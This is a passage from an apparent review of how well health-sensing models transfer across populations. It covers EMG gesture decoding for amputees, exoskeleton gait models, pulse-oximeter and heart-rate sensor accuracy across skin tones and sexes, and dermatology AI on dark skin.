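Odeyemi and Zhang then measured how useful able-bodied data are to amputees. They used two parts of NinaPro, one with 40 able-bodied people and one with 11 people who had lost a hand and part or all of the forearm. Both groups followed the same protocol with the same type of electrodes, attempting 49 movements, plus rest, six times each.

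Their model is a neural network with about 3.3 million adjustable settings. It takes in the signal from each electrode and the electrode's position on the arm. It rescales each signal by that signal's own running average and spread, so that a signal is not at a disadvantage just because it is weak. For each amputee, the researchers trained one version on the 40 able-bodied people, one on the other ten amputees and one on all 50. They then trained each version further on none, one, three or four of that amputee's labelled repetitions of every movement, and tested it on two further repetitions. For comparison, they fitted the standard linear classifier to the same person's repetitions alone.

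| Training data before calibration | No repetitions | One | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 able-bodied people | 0.018 | 0.369 | 0.687 | 0.747 |
| Ten other amputees | 0.017 | 0.285 | 0.552 | 0.605 |
| Both | 0.023 | 0.464 | 0.779 | 0.844 |
| None (linear classifier, user's data only) | not possible | 0.405 | 0.589 | 0.625 |

The scores are macro-F1, averaged over the 11 amputees. Random guessing among 50 movements would score about 0.02, so every model failed in the zero-shot test, in which the new user supplies no labelled data. The able-bodied data cannot be the only cause, because the model trained on other amputees failed just as badly.

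The network is also poor at recognising the movements of a new able-bodied person without calibration. *A Montage-Agnostic Encoder for Calibration-Light Cross-User Gesture Recognition from Surface Electromyography* (Odeyemi and Zhang, 2026) reports a zero-shot macro-F1 of 0.196 for able-bodied people in the same database. The total gap relative to that figure is 0.178. Almost all of it is a difficulty gap, and the transfer gap is about zero. However, when both models are performing at chance level, we cannot tell from their scores which group's data are more useful.

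Odeyemi and Zhang's own results undercut their conclusion, drawn from the zero-shot failure, that generalising to a new population is a fundamentally different problem from generalising to a new user. Generalising from ten amputees to an eleventh also failed, even though the eleventh was a new user from the same population.

How much able-bodied training data help amputees depends on how many repetitions of each movement the new user provides for calibration. With three repetitions, the model trained on able-bodied people beat the linear classifier by 0.098 for amputees, and the same kind of model beat it by 0.108 for able-bodied users. With one repetition, the model was 0.036 behind the linear classifier for amputees but 0.114 ahead for able-bodied users. An amputee who can give only one example of each movement may therefore do slightly better with a linear classifier than with a network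 trained on able-bodied people.

Training on both groups gave the best result at every calibration level. With three repetitions, the combined model beat the linear classifier for all 11 amputees, though for one of them it scored 0.137 against 0.132, both too low to be useful. Atzori and colleagues list this person as having none of the forearm left and no sensation of a phantom hand. The lack of forearm muscle is a more likely explanation for the low scores than having room for only ten electrodes instead of 12, because another amputee with ten electrodes scored 0.920. The remaining nine scored between 0.70 and 0.92.

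### Does the number of people explain the result?

With three repetitions, the transfer gap is −0.135, in favour of the able-bodied data. But the able-bodied group was four times as large and supplied twice as many training windows.

Odeyemi and Zhang argue that the size of the training pool cannot explain the 0.135 difference. In their study of able-bodied users, they trained the network on 39, 20 or nine people and tested it on five others. With three repetitions for calibration, macro-F1 was 0.971, 0.973 and 0.959, respectively. Removing 30 people from training lowered macro-F1 by only 0.012, about a tenth of the difference.

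That comparison does not settle the matter, because a score of 0.97 leaves little room for extra data to help, whereas the amputees' scores were far lower. Amputees also vary more, so ten of them probably cover less of the range of possible users than ten able-bodied people do. Ten people is also close to the minimum for this network. It failed to train with five, and with nine it trained reliably only after the researchers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. Odeyemi and Zhang acknowledge that they are extrapolating from able-bodied people. A direct test would train the network on ten able-bodied people and test it on amputees.

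Adding ten amputees to a pool of 40 people raised macro-F1 by 0.092, and all 11 users benefited. The larger pool alone should not explain this gain, since going from 20 able-bodied people to 39 made no difference for able-bodied users. If pool size hardly matters, as that result suggests, then amputees' data must be especially valuable.

Part of the 0.135 also seems to come from a failure in training. Odeyemi and Zhang found that in some runs the network had collapsed and predicted the same movement every time. They repeated the training at a lower learning rate and say they kept a run that had worked for each person and source. But for one amputee, the model trained on other amputees still scored 0.001, while the model trained on able-bodied people scored 0.702. A network that always predicts the same movement would score about 0.001 on 50 equally common movements, so this run had probably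 collapsed too.

Leaving that person out cuts the difference between the two sources from 0.135 to 0.078, but the able-bodied source still does better for nine of the other ten people. Its advantage therefore looks real for these two pools, though smaller than the average suggests. The result supports using a large able-bodied data set when few amputees are available, but it doesn't show that data from one able-bodied volunteer is more useful than data from one amputee.

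Earlier work on NinaPro shows that a poorly tuned baseline can make other people's data look useful. *Leveraging over intact priors for boosting control and dexterity of prosthetic hands* (Gregori and Caputo, 2016) found that using models from other people reduced the training data an amputee needed by about a factor of ten, whether those people were able-bodied or amputees made little difference. *Adaptive Learning to Speed-Up Control of Prosthetic Hands* (Gregori, Gijsberts and Caputo, 2017) traced this benefit to the baseline, a classifier that used only the amputee's own data but ran with settings chosen to suit transfer between people. With settings tuned to each user, it did as well as the methods that used other people's data.

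Gregori and colleagues also corrected their measure of effort by counting repetitions of a movement instead of individual windows of signal, since a person can only supply whole movements. They still found no benefit from borrowing from other people. A classifier that saw only the outputs of other people's models now did worse when those people were able-bodied than when they were amputees.

These findings need not contradict the 2026 results. The 2017 methods reused finished models, whereas the newer network learns from other people's recordings and then continues to learn from the user's. But Odeyemi and Zhang compared their network with a plain linear classifier, and its lead might have been smaller against a carefully tuned non-linear one like that used in 2017. The linear classifier did well in another NinaPro group, of ten able-bodied people, and there it scored higher than the network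 for every person, averaging 0.802 against 0.586.

### Joint torque and gait phase in exoskeletons

A powered exoskeleton has to push with the right force at the right time. Some controllers use a model to estimate joint torque, the turning force at a joint such as the ankle, and supply a fraction of it. To train the model, researchers calculate the torque using cameras that track the leg and a treadmill that measures the force under each foot. The model learns to estimate the same torque from motion sensors (IMUs) on the leg, so the device can work without the cameras or treadmill.

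Other controllers estimate gait phase, or how far the wearer is through a stride, from 0 percent when a heel lands to 100 percent when the same heel lands again. A preset curve gives the torque for each phase, so if the estimate is wrong, the device pushes too early or too late.

In *Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait*, Weigend, Choe and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on unimpaired walking helps a model estimate ankle torque after a stroke. They had 12,710 strides from six unimpaired people and 1,334 from four stroke survivors, who tire more quickly. They trained some networks on the stroke data alone and others on the unimpaired data first and then the stroke data. They tested each network on a stroke survivor left out of its training.

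They scored the networks with R-squared, which compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Pretraining on unimpaired walking raised R-squared from 0.65 to 0.74 in a network that estimated both torque and whether the foot was on the ground, but only from 0.65 to 0.66 in a network that estimated torque alone.

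Weigend and colleagues suggest that learning both tasks helped the network represent walking more realistically. With four stroke survivors, the improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. It was smaller than the variation in scores between people, which had a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.16 for the network that improved. Pretraining also gave that network 80 extra rounds of training, which may account for some of the gain. Still, average performance did not fall in either network, which is mild evidence that able-bodied data are at least harmless when training continues on patients' data.

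The stroke survivors wore a working exoskeleton during their recordings, whereas the unimpaired people wore none. The researchers therefore had to rotate the unimpaired group's sensor readings to match, and use a foot sensor in place of the exoskeleton's ankle-angle measurement. They did not report how a network trained only on unimpaired people performs on stroke survivors, so neither the total gap nor the transfer gap is known.

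### Adapting while the person walks

A gait-phase model can also keep learning from its wearer. In *Online Adaptation Framework Enables Personalization of Exoskeleton Assistance During Locomotion in Patients*, Kang, Molinaro and colleagues (2025) adapted one to stroke survivors in real time. In *Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Manifold-Aware Experience Replay*, Song and Kang (2026) note that this system handled only one kind of walking task at a time, whereas daily life includes changes of speed and slope.

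In their own experiment, nine able-bodied people imitated the uneven gait that often follows a stroke. Each wore a brace to stiffen the right knee, and they timed their steps to a metronome. The starting model was trained on 15 hours of ordinary walking by 11 able-bodied people. At every third heel strike, the system used the latest strides to update only the model's final layer.

The phase error was about 15 percent of a stride at first, or roughly 0.17 to 0.21 seconds with the metronome set to strides of 1.1 or 1.4 seconds. It settled below 10 percent after the first 30-second task. Everyone imitated the uneven gait throughout, so the initial error could reflect the gait, the change of user or both.

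Continual learning can make a model less accurate on tasks it learned earlier. After five minutes of level walking at one speed, a model that learned only from the latest strides had lost some accuracy on slopes and at the other speed. Song and Kang reduced this loss by storing strides from earlier tasks and mixing them into each update. Across the later tests, phase error was 60 percent lower with the stored strides than without them, and error in the commanded torque was 40 percent lower.

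The method still needs a treadmill that measures force, because labeling a stride requires the time at which each heel landed. The result also may not hold for patients, whose gait may vary more from stride to stride. The trunk-movement detector of Gabler and colleagues, also trained on imitated impairments, did much worse on patients.

### Changing the input instead of the model

Researchers can also leave a model trained on able-bodied people unchanged and alter its input data. Dey and Nair (2024) tried this for artificial legs in *Enhancing Joint Motion Prediction for Individuals with Limb Loss Through Model Reprogramming*. They trained a network on ten able-bodied people to predict how a joint should move, and applied it to three people with below-knee amputations.

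For each moment in an amputee's walking, the researchers searched the able-bodied data for inputs that made the network produce nearly the joint motion they wanted from the prosthesis, and averaged the closest matches. A small additional network then learned to convert the amputee's measurements into these averaged inputs. Its training penalised differences between its output and the averaged inputs and, with 20 times the weight, differences between the final prediction and the desired motion.

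With a tenth of the amputees' data for training, the able-bodied network with altered inputs reached an R-squared of 0.86, compared with 0.71 for a model trained from scratch on the user's own data. With unaltered inputs, the able-bodied network scored −0.32, worse than always predicting the average position. The model trained from scratch caught up once it had 40 percent of the amputees' data, so the able-bodied network reduced the number of recordings needed but did not raise the best accuracy achievable.

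The −0.32 may exaggerate the effect of amputation, because the able-bodied data came from sensors worn on the body while the amputees' data came from a laboratory camera system. An amputee also has no natural motion in the missing joint to copy, so Dey and Nair took the desired motion from able-bodied people of similar height, weight and age. A high score therefore means that the prediction resembles able-bodied walking. Only a trial with a working leg could show whether that motion would be comfortable or stable for somebody with a prosthesis.

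### What an error costs the wearer

The same error can be trivial or serious depending on what the wearer is doing. A prosthetic hand that opens when it should grip drops a cup, but an exoskeleton that pushes at the wrong moment may make a person with poor balance fall. Atzori and colleagues name poor control as one of the main reasons amputees reject powered hands.

Even the best score after three repetitions, 0.779, means roughly one movement in five was misclassified, and everyday use would probably be harder. NinaPro's volunteers sat with their arms resting on a desk and copied movements in a fixed order. Odeyemi and Zhang scored each five-second attempt by a majority vote over all its windows, but a prosthetic hand has to respond long before a five-second movement is over.

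Their tests also took place within one session, so nobody removed the electrodes and put them back. In *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding* (Odeyemi and Zhang, 2026), the network kept most of its accuracy in a second session, but the participants were all able-bodied.

Calibration also takes time and effort. Three repetitions of 49 movements take about 20 minutes at NinaPro's pace of five seconds of movement and three of rest. Three of the 11 amputees stopped their recordings early because of fatigue or pain. Calibrating a prosthesis with six movements would take less than three minutes, making it much easier to recalibrate whenever the electrodes shift.

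Weigend and colleagues took precautions against errors when they tested their torque model on one stroke survivor. The participant wore a harness attached to the ceiling, and a filter smoothed the model's output but delayed it by about 36 milliseconds. Over 159 strides, the model's torque estimates had an R-squared of 0.63. On average, the estimated peaks came within about 2 percent of a stride of the true peaks, but the estimated push-off strength was less accurate. This did not greatly concern the researchers, because they could adjust the strength separately.

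Even a perfect estimate would not guarantee the right assistance, because a controller that supplies a fixed fraction of the wearer's torque gives the least help to people whose ankles produce the least torque. Weigend and colleagues acknowledge that this is not optimal for people with weak ankles.

A trial in people with Parkinson's disease shows that better estimates need not lead to better walking. In *Hip exoskeleton assistance with machine-learning-based state estimation improves gait kinematics of people*, Scherpereel, Bath and colleagues (2026) trained a gait-phase model on eight young able-bodied people and two people with Parkinson's disease. Seven patients completed the protocol, one of whom had contributed to the training data. When the exoskeleton helped swing the leg both forwards and backwards, their hips moved through an 8.4 percent larger range than without the device, and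 their toes cleared the ground by 12.3 percent more.

The researchers then retrained the model's final layer on each wearer's data from the first day. In the five people with usable results, this cut the phase error by 40 percent but did not significantly change their walking compared with the general model. Five people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The general model's timing may also have been good enough already that removing the remaining error would do little for the wearer.

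## Do heart-rate and oxygen sensors work equally well across skin tones, sexes and ages?

In most large hospital studies, oximeters (finger-clip sensors that estimate blood oxygen) miss dangerously low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients. Results are mixed on whether skin tone affects the accuracy of heart-rate sensors, while movement and the choice of device have clearer effects. Models trained to estimate heart rate from light signals are often more accurate for one sex, but which sex depends on the test recordings.

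### How light measures a pulse

Both kinds of sensor use photoplethysmography (PPG), which measures the pulse by shining light into the skin. A watch usually shines green light and detects the light reflected back, while a finger clip shines red and infrared light and detects the light that passes through the finger. With each heartbeat, extra blood enters the small arteries and absorbs light, so the amount reaching the detector dips slightly. If the dips are 0.8 seconds apart, the heart rate is 75 beats per minute.

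The signal has a large steady part, called DC, and a small pulsing part, called AC. Skin, bone, fat and the blood that stays in the tissue absorb light steadily, so they affect the DC level. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin darker, also absorbs light steadily, and it absorbs green light more strongly than red or infrared.

In the simplest model, melanin reduces the steady and pulsing parts of the detected light by the same proportion. If the steady part is 100 units and the pulse is 1, extra melanin that absorbs half the light reduces them to 50 and 0.5, so the pulse is still 1 percent of the steady part. But the detector's electrical noise stays the same. Noise of 0.1 units goes from a tenth of the pulse to a fifth, which makes the beats harder to detect. A brighter light can compensate, but it drains the battery faster.

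### How an oximeter turns light into an oxygen reading

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs less red light and slightly more infrared light when it is carrying oxygen. An oximeter compares the two colours using the ratio

R = (AC red / DC red) / (AC infrared / DC infrared)

As oxygen falls, the red pulse grows relative to the infrared pulse, so R rises. Dividing each pulse by its steady part removes the effects of lamp brightness, finger thickness and, in the simplest model, melanin.

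Manufacturers use healthy volunteers to measure how R relates to oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen), because light scatters through a finger along many paths and physics alone does not give an accurate conversion. The volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while the manufacturer records R and takes blood samples, and the manufacturer then fits a curve to the results. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25 × R, so an R of 0.8 means 90 percent.

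The curve is a simple trained model with one input and a few parameters, and it depends on the volunteers whose data it was fitted to. If R were 0.16 lower in very dark skin than in light skin at the same saturation, a curve fitted to light-skinned volunteers would read 4 points too high in very dark skin, showing 92 percent when the true value is 88. This would be concept shift, because the same R would correspond to a different saturation in each group. One possible cause is that each lamp emits a range of wavelengths and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones, which changes the average wavelength that reaches the blood.

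Adding dark-skinned volunteers would only partly solve this. R does not directly indicate skin tone, so a single curve would fall between the curves that fit each group, closer to that of the group with more volunteers. The device would also have to measure skin tone or use additional wavelengths to be accurate for both.

### How often oximeters miss low oxygen

According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, Bickler and colleagues first reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin, and later found that the error was largest below 80 percent saturation.

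The issue drew much wider attention after Michael Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). They compared oximeter readings from about 10,000 patients with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. Some of the patients had received extra oxygen at a Michigan hospital, and the rest had been in intensive care at 178 hospitals. The researchers counted how often the blood test showed less than 88 percent when the oximeter showed 92 to 96 percent, which can seem acceptable. *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters* calls such a miss "occult hypoxemia".

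Later studies found a difference in the same direction, though usually a smaller one. The table includes Henry and colleagues' study of 26,603 patients, as summarised in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, and *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, a study of 1,061 children.

| Study | Low oxygen missed, White patients | Low oxygen missed, Black patients |
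|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues, one hospital | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| Sjoding and colleagues, 178 hospitals | 6.2% | 17.0% |
| Henry and colleagues, intensive care | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* | 5.8% | 9.6% |

The average errors differ less than one might expect from these percentages. Readings were on average 3.5 points too high in White children and 4.3 points too high in Black children, so both groups shared most of the error. Burnett and colleagues, whose results also appear in the 2023 review, analysed about 151,000 pairs of readings from surgery. The average error was −0.2 points for White patients and +0.6 for Black patients, but the standard deviation was 6.3 points for White patients and 9.1 for Black patients. Errors that vary this much lead to missed cases even when the average is nearly right.

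*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* raises a serious objection to the hospital studies. Nearly all of them combined devices from several manufacturers, so if hospitals with more Black patients happened to buy less accurate oximeters, a difference between devices would look like a difference between races. In the paper's laboratory tests of one manufacturer's sensors, the average errors for Black and White volunteers differed by no more than 0.2 points. The researchers had ties to the manufacturer, and healthy volunteers who keep still are much easier to measure than patients in intensive care. The result is still a good reason to doubt that all oximeters have the same gap.

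Hospital records also contain race, which is only a rough guide to skin tone. In patients with COVID-19 whose true saturation was 85 to 89 percent, Crooks and colleagues found that oximeters overestimated it by an average of 5.8 percentage points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in White patients. Pigment alone would not easily explain why the error was larger in Asian patients than in Black patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that missed low oxygen is probably most common in Black patients, less common in Asian, Latinx and Indigenous patients, and least common in White patients.

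The evidence that these errors harm patients is weaker than the evidence that they occur. Patients whose low oxygen goes undetected fare worse than other patients, but this could be because sicker patients have both less reliable readings and worse outcomes. The review found too few comparable studies to say how much the racial difference in readings affects treatment or survival.

### What regulators ask of manufacturers

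In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test an oximeter on at least two dark-skinned volunteers or 15 percent of the group, whichever is more. The usual measure of accuracy is ARMS, the root mean square of the differences between the oximeter readings and the blood test results. Under the guidance, the ARMS of a finger clip can be up to 3 percentage points.

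A pooled ARMS can hide a gap between groups. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in both groups, but readings average 2 points too high in the 15 percent of volunteers with dark skin and are correct on average in the rest. ARMS is then 1.5 for the lighter group, 2.5 for the darker group and 1.7 overall, well within the limit. Because ARMS squares the errors, it also treats high and low readings alike, although only a reading that is too high conceals low oxygen.

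In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. The draft recommends larger and more inclusive studies that use both subjective and objective methods, according to 24x7 Magazine's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance to Improve Pulse Oximeters*. Consultant360's *FDA Proposes Guidance to Improve Pulse Oximeter Accuracy Across Skin Tones* reports that the guidance covers medical oximeters but not consumer wellness devices.

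The comment period ended on March 10, 2025, but the FDA does not appear to have finalised the guidance. In June 2026, its *Pulse Oximeters* page still listed the draft among its efforts. The draft does not bind manufacturers, and even final guidance would contain only recommendations.

Manufacturers have started to advertise equal performance across skin tones. Medtronic markets an FDA-cleared processor as more consistent across skin tones, and *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports a root-mean-square error (ARMS) of 1.6 percent across diverse skin tones for a new Philips sensor. Separate figures for each skin tone, including the direction of the error, would be stronger evidence.

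### Skin tone, movement and device in heart-rate measurement

Skin tone should affect heart-rate readings less than oxygen readings, because heart rate is calculated only from the timing of the pulses, while oxygen is calculated from their relative size in two colours of light. Movement is a bigger problem for wrist sensors. When the arm swings, the watch shifts against the skin and produces peaks in the signal in time with the steps, which the software may count as heartbeats.

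To separate the effects of skin tone, movement and device, Brinnae Bent and colleagues tested six devices on the same 53 people, at rest and in motion, while chest electrodes recorded their true heart rate (*Investigating Sources of Inaccuracy in Wearable Optical Heart Rate Sensors*, 2020). They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between skin tones. Error was on average 30 percent higher during activity than at rest, and accuracy differed significantly between devices. However, the study had only about nine people in each of its six skin-tone categories, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

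In *Accuracy in Wrist-Worn, Sensor-Based Measurements of Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure* (2017), Anna Shcherbina and colleagues tested seven devices on 60 people and did find higher errors for people with darker skin, for men and for people with a higher body mass index. Movement had a large effect here too. The median error was 5.5 percent during walking but 1.8 percent on a stationary bicycle, where the hands stay on the handlebars.

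*Accuracy of Heart Rate Measurement with Wrist-Worn Wearable Devices in Various Skin Tones* (Koerber et al., 2022) reviewed ten studies with 469 participants. Four found lower accuracy in darker skin, four found no effect, and two had mixed results. Accuracy figures can also miss a difference between groups, because a watch that discards weak signals can look equally accurate for everyone while measuring less of some people's day.

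The disagreement is unsurprising with samples this small and devices this varied. If skin tone had a large effect on all watches, the studies would probably have found it more consistently, but a small effect, or a large one in a few devices, remains plausible.

### Larger models and reweighted training

Neural networks can be less affected by movement than software that times the peaks. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested four networks on wrist recordings from daily activities. The best had an average error of 7.0 beats per minute, compared with 16.8 for timing the peaks on the same data. However, a network's performance also depends on the data used to train it.

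Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025), in *FairTune*, studied how this affects women and men. They started with networks trained on more than 200 million PPG segments, mostly from intensive care, and trained them further on wrist recordings, smartphone recordings of a fingertip, or hospital recordings. They then tested each network on a different one of these data sets. The table shows the difference between women's and men's average heart-rate error, in beats per minute, for a network with 19 million parameters and one with a billion. The last column shows the difference for the smaller network after reweighting, which gives more weight to recordings from whichever sex is less common in the training data.

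| Further training → test | Small network | Large network | Small network, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist → smartphone | 2.36 | 2.64 | 1.30 |
| Wrist → hospital | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| Smartphone → wrist | 6.99 | 6.71 | 6.86 |
| Smartphone → hospital | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Hospital → smartphone | 4.93 | 2.65 | 3.76 |
| Hospital → wrist | 6.75 | 7.57 | 7.59 |

In Panchumarthi and colleagues' results, the demographic gap was wider in the large network in three cases and narrower in three, and the average gap fell from 3.8 to 3.6. These results don't support their claim that larger networks "consistently exacerbated demographic disparities".

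Reweighting also narrowed the gap in three of six cases. In one of these, from hospital to smartphone recordings, the network's average error rose sharply for both sexes, from 16 to 28 beats per minute for men and from 21 to 31 for women. This is levelling down, in which groups become more equal but the worse-served group doesn't benefit.

The improvement from wrist to smartphone recordings looks better because errors fell for both sexes, but reweighting is unlikely to have halved the gap. Women had supplied 54 percent of the wrist recordings, so reweighting changed the weight of each recording by less than 10 percent. The original gap was also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below 0 to almost 5, so much of the change could be variation between training runs.

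All of these networks were also inaccurate on unfamiliar data, with average errors of about 18 to 35 beats per minute before reweighting. They worked from one-second windows, which often contain only one heartbeat. Errors on hospital recordings were about 25 beats per minute for both sexes, so the small gaps between women and men there do not show that the networks worked well for either.

### Changing the share of women in the training data

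Kataria and colleagues tested the effect of representation more directly. They trained four networks on datasets of equal size in which women supplied 20, 50 or 80 percent of the recordings, then tested them on equal numbers of women and men. The four networks, two training sources and three test sets gave 24 comparisons between the three shares.

Equal shares gave the lowest overall error in five of the 24 comparisons and the smallest gap between the sexes in seven. Choosing one of the three shares at random would be expected to win about eight. The results for one network, Chronos-2, trained on hospital recordings, are typical. The figures are women's average error minus men's, in beats per minute:

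| Test recordings | 20% women | 50% women | 80% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| Smartphone | −2.09 | −1.31 | −1.53 |
| Wrist | +2.87 | +2.99 | +2.63 |

The networks were less accurate for women than for men on wrist recordings whatever the training mixture, and quadrupling women's share of the training data barely changed the gap. On smartphone recordings, they were more accurate for women.

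In *FairTune*, however, the networks' errors on wrist recordings from the same source were about 7 beats per minute larger for men than for women. The wrist data come from only 15 people, so a few individuals can determine which sex appears harder to measure. The men in *FairTune*'s version of the data also had more high heart rates than the women. A network that falls back on typical heart rates when it can't extract one from the signal will make larger errors for people who were exercising harder, whatever their sex.

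Some networks may have been relying on typical heart rates. In another of Kataria and colleagues' tests on smartphone recordings, a model given only a person's age, height and weight had an average error of 10.7 beats per minute, compared with 10.1 for the best networks, which were given the pulse signal.

Even the most unequal mixture in these experiments was 20 percent female, so they are weak evidence about whether women need to be in the training data at all. They suggest that once both sexes are reasonably represented, balancing their numbers will not reliably remove a performance gap between them. Neither study compared skin tones.

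### Predictions from months of watch data

Other models use a watch's records to predict a person's health or behaviour. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared many of them on data from 11,894 people. These participants chose to join through an iPhone app, whereas American Life in Realtime recruited a representative sample of Americans. The *OpenMHC* participants had a median age of 39, 77 percent were male, and most of those who reported their ethnicity were White.

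The models ranked in much the same order for women, men, people under 40 and people aged 40 or over, with some exceptions lower down the rankings. One network, LSM-2, was best in all four groups at predicting health and behaviour and at filling in missing data. Women had the lowest scores for 14 of the 15 methods of filling in missing data. The difference was small for LSM-2, which reduced error by 63 percent for women and 65 percent for men compared with repeating the last recorded value. A weaker network reduced error by 0.4 percent for women and 9.3 percent for men.

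Models can rank similarly across groups and still be less accurate for some, because Schuetz and colleagues scored each model against a simple reference method within the same group. If the reference has an error of 10 in one group and 20 in another, a model that halves both errors gets the same score in each group, although its error is still twice as large in the second. The rankings are useful for choosing a model but are little help in identifying the groups for which it performs poorly. Too few participants reported their ethnicity for the study to compare ethnic groups.

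*Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy by ethnicity for models built on Apple Watch data. A model of the optical signal identified people with a history of heart failure with an AUC of 0.88 in White participants and 0.82 in Black participants. But only about 18 of the Black participants had heart failure, and the 95 percent interval for that group runs from 0.70 to 0.92. For identifying people who took calcium-channel blockers, a type of blood-pressure drug, the AUC was 0.78 in White participants and 0.79 in Black participants.

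The heart-failure results were almost the same for men (AUC 0.89) and women (AUC 0.88). They differed more by age, with an AUC of 0.75 in people aged 33 or under and 0.89 in those over 47. Heart failure in young adults is rare and often has different causes, so the sensor may not be the reason for this gap.

### Errors that retraining can and cannot correct

An oximeter's error has a systematic part and a random part. A better calibration curve could remove the systematic part if the device could detect skin tone, but not the random part, because the same person's R can vary at the same oxygen level. In Burnett and colleagues' surgical data, correcting the average error for Black patients would shift their readings by 0.6 points and leave the standard deviation at 9.1. Some of that scatter comes from real changes in oxygen between the two measurements, but reducing the rest would need better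 hardware or a better signal.

Calibrating a pulse oximeter to each patient also works less well for Black patients. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined US veterans on general wards whose oximeter reading had closely matched a blood test. The match gave some reassurance that a later normal reading could be trusted for White patients, but less for Black patients, because their errors varied more from one reading to the next.

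The wrist recordings in *FairTune* show the opposite case, a gap that arises mainly in the model. The network trained further on smartphone recordings had a gap of 7.0 beats per minute between the sexes. Training on other wrist recordings reduced it to 0.5, with average errors of 4.6 for men and 4.1 for women. The sensor was the same, so it must have captured enough of the pulse for both sexes. (With only 15 people, some may have supplied both training and test recordings, which would make 0.5 too optimistic.)

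Retraining helps least when a model never receives the original signal. The models in *OpenMHC* use heart rates and step counts that Apple's software has already calculated. If the watch missed a pulse or discarded a weak reading, that information is lost before training begins, and adding data from more people whose pulses the watch also misses will not recover it.

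## How large are the gaps in medical images and heart tracings?

Chest X-ray models miss illness more often in some groups of patients than in others, and some of the widest gaps are between age groups. Skin-disease models do worse on dark skin, though differences in the mix of diseases may cause more of the errors than skin tone does. However, a heart-tracing model trained on a narrow population worked well for every racial group tested. Almost all of these comparisons measure the total gap, because researchers rarely trained a second model on the disadvantaged group alone.

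### Skin disease on light and dark skin

Inflammation usually looks red on pale skin, but it can look brown, purple or grey on dark skin. A network trained mostly on images of pale skin may therefore rely on redness that is missing in a dark-skinned patient. Researchers usually record skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark).

In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues published Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions. According to *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), the set has three skin-tone groups (types I and II, III and IV, and V and VI), and a biopsy established whether each lesion was malignant. The labels therefore don't depend on how well a doctor can read a photograph of dark skin.

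Daneshjou and colleagues used DDI to test existing models, including the prominent ModelDerm and DeepDerm. The models did worse on dark skin than on light skin, and so did dermatologists who judged the photographs. The researchers then fine-tuned models by training them further on DDI's more diverse images, and the gap between light and dark skin closed.

The dermatologists' gap might arise because malignant lesions are harder to recognise on dark skin, or because dermatologists, like the models, learned mostly from light-skinned patients. The fine-tuning result favours the second explanation, at least for the models, because new training data removed the gap without any change to the camera or the task. But that result comes from a single collection of 656 images, divided between training and testing, so a moderate gap could remain undetected.

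The models also did worse on DDI as a whole than on their developers' original test images. Unfamiliar clinics could explain the drop, though this is less likely for DeepDerm. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier paper on the same images, reports that DeepDerm's training data included images from the hospitals that supplied DDI.

The mix of diseases in each group is a stronger alternative to skin tone as an explanation for the gap. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 percent of images of common diseases and 50 percent of images of rare ones, whatever the patient's skin tone. If rare diseases make up 10 percent of the light-skin images and 40 percent of the dark-skin images, accuracy is 86 percent on light skin and 74 percent on dark skin, a 12-point gap caused entirely by the disease mix.

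*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) examines this possibility and finds only a small skin-tone effect on DDI. It notes that pooled analyses of other data put the effect at a few points of AUC. It also cites evidence from Rikhye and colleagues that differences in error between groups in a commercial remote-dermatology system came from the mix of conditions, not from demographics.

A developer collecting new data needs more pictures of familiar diseases on dark skin if skin tone is the problem, or pictures of the missing diseases on any skin if disease mix is the problem. Fine-tuning on DDI could have helped for either reason, because the collection includes both uncommon diseases and dark skin.

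Newer models that combine images with text have not obviously solved the problem. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) tested several on photographs of the ten most common diseases in Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection labelled by skin tone. Google's MedGemma 1.5 scored 28.1 percent and LLaVA-Med scored 9.8 percent on type VI, the darkest skin, which was the worst group for both. Random guessing among ten equally common diseases would score 10 percent.

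The makers of a competing model, SkinGPT-R1, reported these low scores, and they had an interest in showing that the alternatives do badly. The scores also cover only the worst-performing group, so they don't measure the gap between groups. A model that scores 28 percent on the darkest skin might score 35 percent on the lightest, which would make it poor at the task overall, or it might score 80 percent, which would be a large gap.

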